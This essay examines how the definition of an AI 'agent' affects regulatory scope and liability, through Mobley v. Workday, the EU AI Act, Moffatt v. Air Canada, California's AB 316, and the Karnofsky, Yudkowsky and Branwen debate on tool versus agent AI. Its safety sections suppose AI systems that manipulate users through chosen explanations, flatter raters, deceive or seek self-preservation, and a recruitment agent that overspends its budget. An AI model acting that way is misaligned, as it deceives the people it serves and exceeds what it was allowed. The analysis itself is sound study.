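# How the definition of "agent" shapes safety claims and regulatory scope

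## What a definition of "agent" decides

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps towards a goal, with limited human direction of each step. Lawmakers, courts, regulators and AI companies have to decide which products fit this or a competing definition, because duties depend on the answer. Disputes over the definition are usually about who must do what and who pays. If a product counts as an agent, it may fall under a law that would not otherwise apply. Its maker may have to test it before release, or may be sued over a rejection letter that a manager at another organization approved.

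Suppose a software company sells employers a recruitment assistant. The software ranks job applicants, emails rejections and buys job adverts, and it has an approval button for a manager. It ranks older applicants low, and one of them sues.

The recruitment assistant's code is the same whether it is classed as a tool, an agent or an independent actor, but the classification affects who is responsible for a hiring decision. If it is a tool, the law treats it much like a spreadsheet, and the employer is responsible for the decision it made with the software's help. If it is an agent, the software company may also be liable to the applicant, and regulators may ask what the software can do unsupervised. If it is an independent actor, the employer and the software company can both blame the software. The applicant then has nobody to sue, because software lacks legal personhood, the capacity to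 hold rights and duties, own property and be sued in one's own name.

A real lawsuit closely resembles the example. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday, a human-resources software vendor, and got none of them. He sued Workday in February 2023 and named no employer in the complaint, as Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent*. Workday defends itself by describing its software as a tool. In a filing of 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). But according to Mobley, Workday had told customers on its website that the product could shorten hiring by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), the US District Court for the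 Northern District of California let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent".

### Two meanings of one word

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) contrasts AI agents, which plan, use outside tools and adapt over a long run of actions, with software that produces one output for each request. *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), from the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum of four UK regulators, makes a similar distinction. A chatbot becomes an agent when it uses what it looks up in a loop of planning and acting to finish a task with several steps, but looking something up is not enough by itself. The recruitment assistant qualifies because it sends emails and buys adverts. It is less clear whether its ranking alone would qualify.

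Lawyers used the word first, and they mean something else by it. In US common law, which the American Law Institute sets out in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The principal must also agree, and the agent must act only for the principal's benefit, as Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law*. Software that pursues a goal has not agreed to act for anyone. A comment in the *Restatement* rules out computer programs as agents or principals, and Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, calls that the apparent consensus, although some scholars would treat a computer like a human agent whenever its user treats it like one. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) calls it a mistake to equate AI agents with legal agents. Something can be an agent in one sense but not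 the other. The recruitment assistant can be an AI agent in the engineer's sense without being anybody's agent in law. A company can be an employer's agent in law without using any AI, like the benefits administrator in a 1982 case, *Spirt*, which broke the law by calculating pensions from mortality tables that favoured men. In the Workday case, the alleged agent is the company, not its software.

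### How a scope definition works

A scope definition is the wording in a law or policy that determines which systems or people it covers. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into four parts: what the rules cover, whom they cover, where they apply and when. The word "agent" can affect more than one of these. It would help determine what a law about AI systems covers, but in the employment statutes behind the Workday case it determines whom the rules cover, because Congress defined "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Congress did not define "agent" itself.

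Drafters first pick a term and define it. Someone then compares a particular system with the definition, often the company that makes the system, with a regulator or a court checking later. If the system matches, duties follow.

The EU's AI Act illustrates the sequence. Its definition of an AI system covers most AI agents, but meeting that definition alone brings few duties. Most of the substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it is intended for one of the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment. The provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, first assesses whether it is high-risk, and national authorities oversee that assessment. The duties for the listed uses begin in December 2027.

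The European Commission's draft examples for employment classify recruitment software by task, regardless of whether it is called an "agent", so the recruitment assistant's functions fall into different categories. Ranking applicants is high-risk even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are still a primary input to the decision. The manager's button would therefore not change the product's classification. Targeting job adverts at chosen social media users is also high-risk, since people who never learn of a vacancy cannot apply for it. Software that schedules interviews or emails applicants to acknowledge their applications is exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. A rejection email is harder to classify, because sending it is clerical work but choosing who gets it is not.

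Once a definition exists, a company whose product falls close to its boundary can change the product or the way it describes it. The maker of the recruitment assistant could reduce it to a database that organises the contents of CVs for recruiters to search, which the Commission's draft treats as exempt. That redesign would remove the feature that worried lawmakers, so the rule would have done some good even though it no longer applied to the product.

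It would be easier for the maker to leave the software unchanged and state in the terms of service that customers must not use it to select candidates. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a disclaimer is not enough if the provider's examples and marketing promote the excluded use, and any limit has to appear clearly and consistently across all the materials. Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this clarification, but they say it is still unsettled whether authorities may look past a provider's stated intention to how people actually use an agent. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

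### Catching too much or too little

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that do not need regulation, given the aim of the rules, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett shows that one definition can fail both ways. If a legislature defined AI as any system that can achieve goals in the world, the definition would cover game-playing programs, which do not need regulation. It would miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably identify pedestrians, because such a car does not achieve its goals, even though it is the car that most needs regulation.

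Definitions of "agent" have the same problem. Suppose a law meant to protect job applicants covered "AI systems that decide without human involvement". It would not cover the recruitment assistant, because a manager approves its rejections, even if the manager approves hundreds at a time without opening a file. If the law instead covered "AI systems that take actions", it would cover the interview scheduler, which doesn't affect anyone's chances of getting a job.

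Familiar product names define a rule's scope no better than technical terms do. Schuett compares two virtual assistants, one that reminds its user of friends' birthdays and one that can buy products. Only the second seems to call for consumer protection, but a rule about "virtual assistants" would treat them alike. Schuett proposes dropping the broad term and combining narrower elements: how developers built a system, what people use it for and what it can do. No single element is enough. For example, a rule for machines that can physically move things would cover both industrial robots and vending machines.

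### Labels and functions

Many of these drafting choices are between label-based and function-based criteria. A label-based criterion depends on what people call a system or what its maker says it is designed to be. The maker of the recruitment assistant could therefore escape a rule for "software sold as an autonomous hiring agent" by changing its marketing. A function-based criterion depends on what the system does in use and what follows from it. Changing the marketing would not affect whether the assistant falls under a rule for "software whose output settles who gets an interview."

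Real tests often combine label-based and functional criteria. Under the AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" is basically label-based, because it is the use the provider intends, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Commission's draft guidelines add a functional element. If a provider presents a system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as part of the intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and foreseeable given what the system can do.

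Judge Rita Lin's order in the Workday case defines "agent" by function. Lin asked which function the employers had delegated and gave no weight to the vendor's use of software to perform it. As alleged, that function was rejecting some applicants and advancing others, which employers traditionally do themselves. Chang adds that the parties cannot settle the question by contract, because under the *Restatement* a vendor that calls itself an independent contractor may still be an agent. Chang would apply the test to vendors that take part in the decision, but not to those that only supply a tool, such as a database with no scoring layer.

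Function-based tests are harder to dodge, but they are slow to apply. A regulator can read a label before a product goes on sale, while finding out what software did to particular people takes records, experts and argument. More than three and a half years after Mobley sued, Workday is still contesting whether its AI scored the people who have joined the age-discrimination claim (more than 15,000, by Bot Mutiny's count). Lin's 2024 ruling did not settle this, because a court at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they state a plausible claim.

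### Where the classification counts

Whether a system is classified as an agent affects whether a law covers it, whether it triggers a safety framework and who is liable for what it does. The recruitment assistant can be classified differently for each of these purposes.

A trigger is a condition that activates a duty or a safety measure. In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with part of the AI Act, the trigger is the model's capability. Developers who follow the Code and whose models are powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must assess four dangers, including loss of control and cyber offence. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they must test the model with tools attached, the way an AI agent would use it, and hold back deployment if the risk is unacceptable. The company selling the recruitment assistant would probably never meet this condition,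 while the company whose model the assistant runs on might have met it long before any employer signed a contract.

Liability works differently, because the question comes up after the harm and somebody has to bear the cost. At a hearing in the Workday case, the judge asked the company to suppose that a vendor sells a screening tool knowing that it rejects everyone who attended a historically black college, and that the employers who buy it do not know. Workday's lawyer accepted that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if an employer knew what was happening. If the vendor is not an agent, then apparently nobody is liable for intentional discrimination, even though the vendor plainly intended it. The US District Court treated that gap as the reason Congress had put the word "agent" into the statutes.

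Parties to such disputes tend to take one of three approaches. One is to narrow the term. Workday argued that "agent" in the employment statutes makes employers liable for their agents' actions but does not make the agents themselves liable. Judge Lin found this reading contrary to the statutes' plain language.

Another approach is to widen the definition. The DRCF counts recommender systems, which pick the next film or product to show, as possible AI agents if they take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. This breadth does little harm in the DRCF's paper, which creates no duties, and its four member regulators hold that existing UK law applies to AI agents anyway. In a statute with heavy obligations, the same definition would be seriously over-inclusive.

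A company can also try to shift responsibility to the system, as Air Canada did with its website chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Lin warned that Workday's position would similarly let companies avoid liability for hiring decisions by saying that they had handed the job to AI. The DRCF's position for the UK is that a system's autonomy does not diminish the legal responsibility of the organisation that uses it. A company facing the rejected applicant could benefit from arguing either that the software was too passive to have decided anything, as in narrowing, or that it decided everything by itself, as in shifting.

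## The argument that a system is only a tool

The claim that software is too passive to have decided anything is older than the Workday case. AI researchers argued over a version of it in 2012, when they were asking how to keep a very capable AI from doing harm. In a safety debate or a courtroom, it goes roughly like this:

1. The system only produces information.
2. Harm therefore needs a person to act on that information.
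3. The system will stay that way.
4. So it needs less scrutiny than a system that acts.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. If the recruitment assistant only ranked applicants, the first premise would be true. The second would protect applicants only if the manager read the ranking carefully enough, and the third would become false if the vendor shipped an update that emailed rejections.

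### Karnofsky's case for tools

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in a critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to build a "Friendly" AI, a powerful agent whose goals would be safe for humanity. Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* that the institute assumed artificial general intelligence (AGI), software able to do most intellectual work, would have to be an agent.

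His counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. Nothing in the program would lead it to trick the user into taking the route.

Karnofsky reduced the difference between tools and agents to a single step. Both calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, whereas a tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that scored well. In almost all modern software, programmers can separate calculating A from executing it, so they can choose the tool version. For example, IBM's Watson spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could as easily have listed its top candidates with their scores.

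The appeal is easiest to see when the instruction is bad. *Tools versus agents*, a short post on the same debate, gives the example of an AI that is told to "prevent human suffering" and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, while a tool would print both, and the user could pick the second.

Karnofsky also tried to answer objections in advance. If the tool needs more data, he argued, it can recommend how to collect them and leave the collecting to people. A programmer who builds an agent anyway, to gain power before rivals do, is ignoring conventional wisdom about safety and would probably ignore the institute's theories too. The remedy would then be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

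### What the display step hides

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that the tool was simple only when described in English. Karnofsky had sketched his AGI as a short program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores it and reports the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky objected that the sketch left the hard parts unexplained, including the report. To explain a plan that no human could have devised, the program may have to model the user, predict what the user will come to believe, and select an explanation on that basis, which would already be an action directed at a person.

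In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks a program for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that death is certain and near, the patient gives up and dies, and the disease is gone at no cost. A program scored on the accuracy of its predictions can do well by making them come true, and one scored on outcomes can do well by telling the user something false but useful.

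None of this applies to Google Maps, which doesn't choose its directions by modelling what drivers will believe. The disagreement is about whether a system that explained much harder plans could also choose its explanations without modelling what people will believe. Language models provide some support for Yudkowsky's view. Companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that people like, whether or not those answers are correct.

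Yudkowsky's other technical point is that a planner's result depends on how it searches as well as on how it scores plans. A route planner cannot check every route, so it uses shortcuts in its search, and some of the faster ones guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best. Harder problems need more inventive searches. Researchers needed about 30 years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A planner that improved on their solutions would have to do original computer science and write its own code, so a lot could happen inside the "tool" before it displayed anything.

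Even plain information can have large effects when enough people follow it. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, makes this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* with Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps. So many drivers follow it and similar apps that traffic changes. Traffic can even get worse for everybody when each driver takes the route that looks fastest, and residents of Los Angeles and other places regularly accuse the apps of causing this. Google Maps still isn't an AI agent, but little follows from the first premise about how much harm a system can do.

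### The person in between

The second premise is nearly true by definition if the system has no way to act. But the conclusion follows only if the person notices bad suggestions and refuses them.

Yudkowsky gives two cases in which it is difficult for people to check a system's recommendation. If a player asks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, why it recommends a pawn move, the accurate answer is a tree of billions of move sequences. If an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to confirm that the protein folds as predicted. After a dozen such answers, users are accepting the recommendations on trust. Branwen adds that people check a system less as they come to trust it, and cites researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out the drawback that matters most to the reader.

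"Advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, illustrates how the human role can shrink. By Branwen's account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players, who were not necessarily grandmasters, picked among moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. This evidence concerns only playing strength, and human approval can serve other purposes. A manager who reviews rejections, for example, is there partly to keep the employer within the law, which a win rate would not measure.

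Ranking creates a further difficulty because it can harm people without anyone acting on their cases. If the recruitment assistant ranks an applicant 400th and the manager stops reading at 50, the applicant does not get the job. The manager did not reject the applicant and may not know they exist.

### Pressure to become an agent

Branwen thinks the third premise, which is a prediction, is wrong for two reasons. The first is economic. Users want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a means to that. Requiring a person to approve each step also slows the process down. If human oversight accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, better software can make the system at most twice as fast.

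The pressure to shorten or remove human approval grows as the software improves. Suppose the recruitment assistant takes nine minutes to process an application and the manager takes one minute to approve the result. If a new model cuts the processing time to six seconds, the total falls from 10 minutes to 1.1 minutes, and the manager's approval accounts for 91% of it. Further work on the software could save at most six seconds, so anyone who wants a faster product will look for ways to shorten or remove the approval step.

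Branwen's other reason is that acting makes a system better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult a database will tend to beat one that must answer from a fixed data set, as a tool does under Karnofsky's definition. Branwen also offers a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to communicate.

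Branwen notes that the proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also compares only performance, and a hospital might well prefer a slower system whose decisions a doctor signs off on. Branwen accepts that regulation, the fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing together may slow the move to agents or stop it in some places, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

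Karnofsky thought that tools were the natural form of software. Yudkowsky answered that most code acts without a user's approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix automatically, but people notice the small part of software that interacts with them.

### How a text generator becomes an agent

A language model takes in text, puts out text and stops, so it fits the first premise about as well as Google Maps does. A developer can turn it into an AI agent by writing an ordinary program around it, which engineers often call a scaffold. For the recruitment assistant the program would work like this:

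1. It sends the model a goal, such as filling a vacancy, with a list of tools (search the CVs, send an email, buy an advert) and a format for requesting one.
2. The model produces text. If the text contains a request in that format, the program carries it out.
3. The program adds the result to the earlier text and sends everything back to the model.
4. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or spending.

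The model has produced only text throughout. Applicants receive emails because the surrounding program treats some of that text as commands. In Karnofsky's terms, the developer has replaced "summarise" with "execute" without changing the model. Karnofsky used the separation between the two steps to show that programmers could always choose to build a tool. As commenters on his post noted, the same separation lets anyone with access to a model turn it into an agent. Branwen had thought a related worry, that a tool might contain agent-like planning, was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating agents.

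Companies now commonly sell AI products that run a model in a loop. In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding products that both came out in 2025, the model reads files, edits them, runs tests and continues from the results. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, systems that plan and act across almost all the tasks people can do.

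The history doesn't fully fit either side's account. Language models acquired broad abilities largely by predicting text, without anyone giving them a goal to pursue in the world, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to the institute's. Companies then openly turned these models into agents for paying customers, whereas Karnofsky had pictured a programmer throwing caution aside to gain power.

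This means, for the third premise, that "tool" describes how a model is set up and used, and can't be a permanent property of the model. A vendor that runs its own software can promise to keep it a tool, but a company that lets others build on its model can promise this only if it controls what they may do with it. A regulator who examined the model alone would find a text generator, which is a good reason for the EU's Code of Practice to have developers test models with tools attached.

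### Bounded services and Scientist AI

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different way to keep advanced AI within limits. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that general intelligence need not take the form of one agent. It could be a large collection of services, each for a particular task, including the development of new services. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, and agents would be one kind of product among many. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

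Drexler's proposal depends less on the first premise than Karnofsky's does, because it allows a bounded service to act. The recruitment assistant could spend up to €500 on adverts for one vacancy until Friday. The budget and the deadline make it safer, and an inspector can check both.

On competition, Drexler takes nearly the opposite view to Branwen. He holds that AGI agents offer no compelling value beyond what services can provide, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. He thinks effective human oversight makes a design more valuable. He also warns that services could make dangerous agents easier to build or give power to bad actors, and that competition may favour systems that produce perversely appealing messages. His case for safety depends heavily on the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour, which he leaves to further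 study. Developers often take one general model and confine it to a job with instructions and permissions, rather than building a separate system for every task, as the word "services" might suggest. Instructions and permissions are easier to loosen than the limits of a system that can only translate.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have revived the idea of a system that doesn't act. Their proposal, Scientist AI, is designed to be non-agentic. They start from evidence that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as self-preservation.

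The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and an inference system uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both keep track of uncertainty, so the answer should be less confident when theories that fit the data disagree. The system is supposed to explain the world, as a scientist would, without pursuing goals in it. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the approach.

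Scientist AI is intended to help human researchers, including those who work on AI safety, and to serve as a guardrail for agents that other people build despite the risks. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability was too high.

The design answers one of Yudkowsky's objections. If training rewards well-calibrated probabilities rather than the user's approval, the system has less incentive to manipulate the user. But somebody still has to specify what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, and Yudkowsky's complaint about instructions that are clear only in English applies to both. A system that can predict the results of any action can also help choose actions, so a developer could turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. Access to a Scientist AI would therefore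 need to be restricted. Branwen's economic argument also applies, since companies that want agents will not buy a Scientist AI instead. The guardrail is the better answer to this objection, because it is useful even if companies use agents anyway.

### The tool defence in court

Workday's defence in *Mobley v. Workday* has the same structure. Workday argues that employers set the criteria, the software applies them, and recruiters decide, so any discrimination would be the employer's doing.

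Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. His CV lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. According to his complaint, one employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Hewlett Packard rejected him for a job whose requirements mirrored those of the contract job he was already doing there.

In the *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin raised the central question of whether Mobley had alleged enough to show that Workday designed its tools to take part in decisions, "rather than simply automating criteria preset by employers". In July 2024 the court held that he had. The rejections in the middle of the night made it plausible that no person had been involved.

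Lin then explained that a spreadsheet's maker is not an employer's agent when the employer uses the spreadsheet to sort people by date of birth and filter out everyone over 40, because the spreadsheet plays no part in determining whom to hire. Lin also excluded a company that provides the email service used to send rejections. In the spreadsheet example, the employer supplies the rule and knows what it is. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools used machine learning and biased training data. If so, part of the rule came from Workday, and the employer might never have seen it.

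Workday also relied on *Miller v. Maxwell's International*, a 1993 appeals court ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable under the same statutes. Lin found that the reasoning in *Miller* did not apply, because Workday is not an individual with limited resources and nobody had alleged that its customers controlled its tools as tightly as employers control their staff. Lin added that under Workday's argument, the benefits administrator in *Spirt* could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less, instead of calculating benefits itself.

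Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an "employment agency" because the complaint showed only that it screens applicants, not that it finds them. Lin also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is different from intending that effect. Lin allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed. These concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, regardless of intent.

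The argument about recommendations returned in 2025, when Mobley asked to notify people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and whom it had "denied employment recommendations" (quoted in Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*). Workday replied that it does not offer employment recommendations, so the group had no members, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with a job posting and gives the employer a grade such as "strong" or "low". Workday can call the grade information, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications could reasonably read "low" as advice.

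Lin gave the group preliminary approval in May 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test for approval as lenient. Mobley met it by alleging a unified policy, the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants".

In June 2026 Lin allowed further claims under California law and the federal disability statute, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). California's law can apply to applicants elsewhere because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in the state. The disability claim concerns indirect signs of illness, such as gaps in a work history. Workday responded that its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits. That does not fully answer the claim, because software can penalise a gap in employment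 without a record of the illness that caused it.

In its November 2026 filings, Workday relies more on how each customer uses the product. It argues that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features, and that recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to reject. If so, a court would have to decide separately for each job whether Workday was an agent. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs want to represent applicants to hundreds of employers over six years, which Workday says could mean millions of people. If the judge agrees with Workday, most applicants will probably never have their claims heard, because few people can afford experts to examine the software behind a single rejection.

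Workday also points to the applicants' own statements, which report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison does not show whether the features changed anyone's chances, because most job applications end in rejection or silence. However, according to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, which the data did not record, and gave no opinion on causation. The hearing on both of Workday's filings is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that the software rejected or discriminated against anyone.

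### When the argument holds

"Only a tool" can be a good safety argument. Software with no way to send email cannot send someone a rejection, however badly the model performs. Withholding a permission rules out a whole class of accidents, and checking that it has been withheld is much easier than verifying a claim about a model's intentions.

The argument holds only if no other software acts on the system's output automatically and the person who receives the output can check it against something else. A driver can see that a recommended road is closed, but a manager with a list of applicants' scores can check them only by reading the applications, which is the work the software was meant to save. If customers can connect the system to email or let it run unattended, the vendor's description of it as only a tool stops being accurate when one of them does.

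Some dangers remain even with all of this in place. A person who wants instructions for making a weapon needs only information, so the second premise is true in that case but doesn't reduce the danger. Companies address this danger with capability thresholds, which are based on what a model could help someone do, whether or not the model itself acts.

Scale also matters, because a flaw in shared software could affect the same applicant at several employers, whereas a prejudiced recruiter affects applicants at only one. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software, by the company's count. The number of applicants at a single employer matters too. A florist with 12 applicants can use the recruitment assistant's ranking and still read every application, so "only a tool" is a fair description. If a supermarket chain has 10,000 applicants and its managers read only the top 50 applications,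 the other 9,950 people are in practice rejected on the ranking alone.

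## The argument that an AI system acted on its own

A company that cannot pass its software off as a passive tool may claim the opposite, that the software was so independent that nobody at the company is to blame. Suppose an employer gives the recruitment assistant €500 for job adverts, and it orders €20,000 worth from a jobs website. The website sends a bill. The employer replies that it never placed the orders, and its reply depends on three premises:

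1. The software chose to place the orders, and no person did.
2. When somebody's free choice causes harm, that somebody is responsible, and whoever acted earlier is not.
3. Software can be the somebody.

In law, a later choice can sometimes break the chain of responsibility. If a driver leaves a car unlocked and a thief takes it and runs someone over, a court may hold that the theft, not the driver's carelessness, caused the injury. But there are large exceptions. The driver may still be liable if the theft was foreseeable. An employer normally pays for harm its employees do in the course of their work, even though they make free choices all day. So an employer that persuaded a court to treat the recruitment assistant like a member of staff would probably still owe the money.

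The argument fails because it assumes that software can take over the responsibility. Software has no legal personhood, so it cannot owe the website €20,000. Similarly, a haulage firm that neglects a lorry's brakes is responsible if the lorry rolls down a hill, even though nobody at the firm decided that it should.

The software may still have chosen the act, and this can matter as evidence. A defendant in a negligence case is generally liable only for harm that it could reasonably have foreseen and that its carelessness caused. How the software came to place the orders is relevant to both questions. The records might show that the website's checkout page returned an error message after every successful order, so the software kept trying. The website would then have caused much of its own loss, and the employer could argue this without blaming the software.

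### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The usual example of the argument is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept requests after travel.

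Moffatt bought tickets there and back, and on 17 November applied for the reduced rate. Air Canada refused to pay, although one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. He found that it had failed in its duty to take reasonable care that its statements to customers were accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

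The damages were C$650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and the bereavement fare, which was about C$380 each way plus taxes and charges. Interest of C$36.14 and tribunal fees of C$125 brought the total to C$812.02. The award seems to be C$10 too low, because the ticket prices Rivers lists, C$794.98 and C$845.38, add up to C$1,640.36, but he used a total of C$1,630.36.

Rivers wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". People often attribute those words to the airline. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", among whom it counted the chatbot, and it gave no reasons. Taken literally, this argument would also excuse the airline for whatever its human staff tell customers, which makes it broader and even less plausible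 than Rivers's version. Rivers called it "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

The ruling only modestly supports a general rule. The tribunal decides small claims, and its decisions do not bind the courts. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms without supplying them, so a better-prepared airline might have had a contractual defence, though preparation would hardly have helped its claim about the chatbot. The chatbot was also not an AI agent, because it only answered a question. Rivers reasoned that a false statement is the same whether it comes from a chatbot or a static page, but that comparison does not cover actions a static page cannot take, such as ordering €20,000 of adverts.

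### California's one-sentence rule

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, added a section to the state's Civil Code that bars this argument. When someone sues over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The section does not mention agents. It defines AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, at whatever level of autonomy, which would include many spam filters. In a law that required safety tests, a definition this broad would cover far too many systems. Here it does little harm, because the owner of a spam filter loses only the weak argument that the filter acted on its own. The vendor of the recruitment assistant and the employer that uses it also lose that argument, although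 each may still blame the other.

TechNet, a technology industry association, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They accepted its aim but feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence on causation, foreseeability or the fault of other parties. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, said that the bill stopped defendants only from asserting that AI had caused the harm on its own. Plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case, and defendants could still present relevant evidence against it. The enacted text expressly preserves all three kinds of evidence and any other affirmative defence, so companies do not have to rely on the committee's assurance.

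The committee's analysis also acknowledged that there were no examples of this defence succeeding. Its only example of an attempt was Air Canada's, taken from a BBC article that attributed Rivers's phrase to the airline. A sponsor of the bill, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to wait decades while companies tested the defence in court. Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that the bill would not make any plaintiff's case easier to prove. AB 316 therefore probably changes few outcomes, though it may shorten some trials.

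A vendor can still make part of the argument by claiming that the harm was unforeseeable. The vendor of the recruitment assistant could say that no reasonable company would have predicted that the software would ignore its budget. A court can check this claim about what people knew against test results, customer complaints and earlier accidents. The claim gets weaker each time something similar happens. It may well succeed for the first accident of its kind, and in a negligence case the injured person would then get nothing.

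### Existing law in the UK and product law in the EU

UK regulators have reached a similar position without a new statute, since the DRCF's four members hold that existing law applies to AI agents. One of them, the Competition and Markets Authority, has been able since April 2025 to fine businesses up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. A British airline whose chatbot misled passengers could not expect to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot acted on its own.

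On 30 October 2026 the regulators addressed a different group of products, personal AI agents that act for consumers. Their joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), covers how existing law applies to these agents. In November they wrote to ministers about what they expect of firms that sell such agents (DRCF, 2026). With a personal agent, the person who needs protection is often the one who gave the instruction, so holding the user responsible for whatever the agent does is not enough.

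The EU's new Product Liability Directive goes further by removing the question of fault for some kinds of harm. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and a company that develops an AI agent or sells it under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer cannot use a contract clause against the victim.

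According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A company that tells a court nobody expected what its agent did may therefore be helping to prove the defect. The manufacturer can still use one version of the foreseeability defence, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

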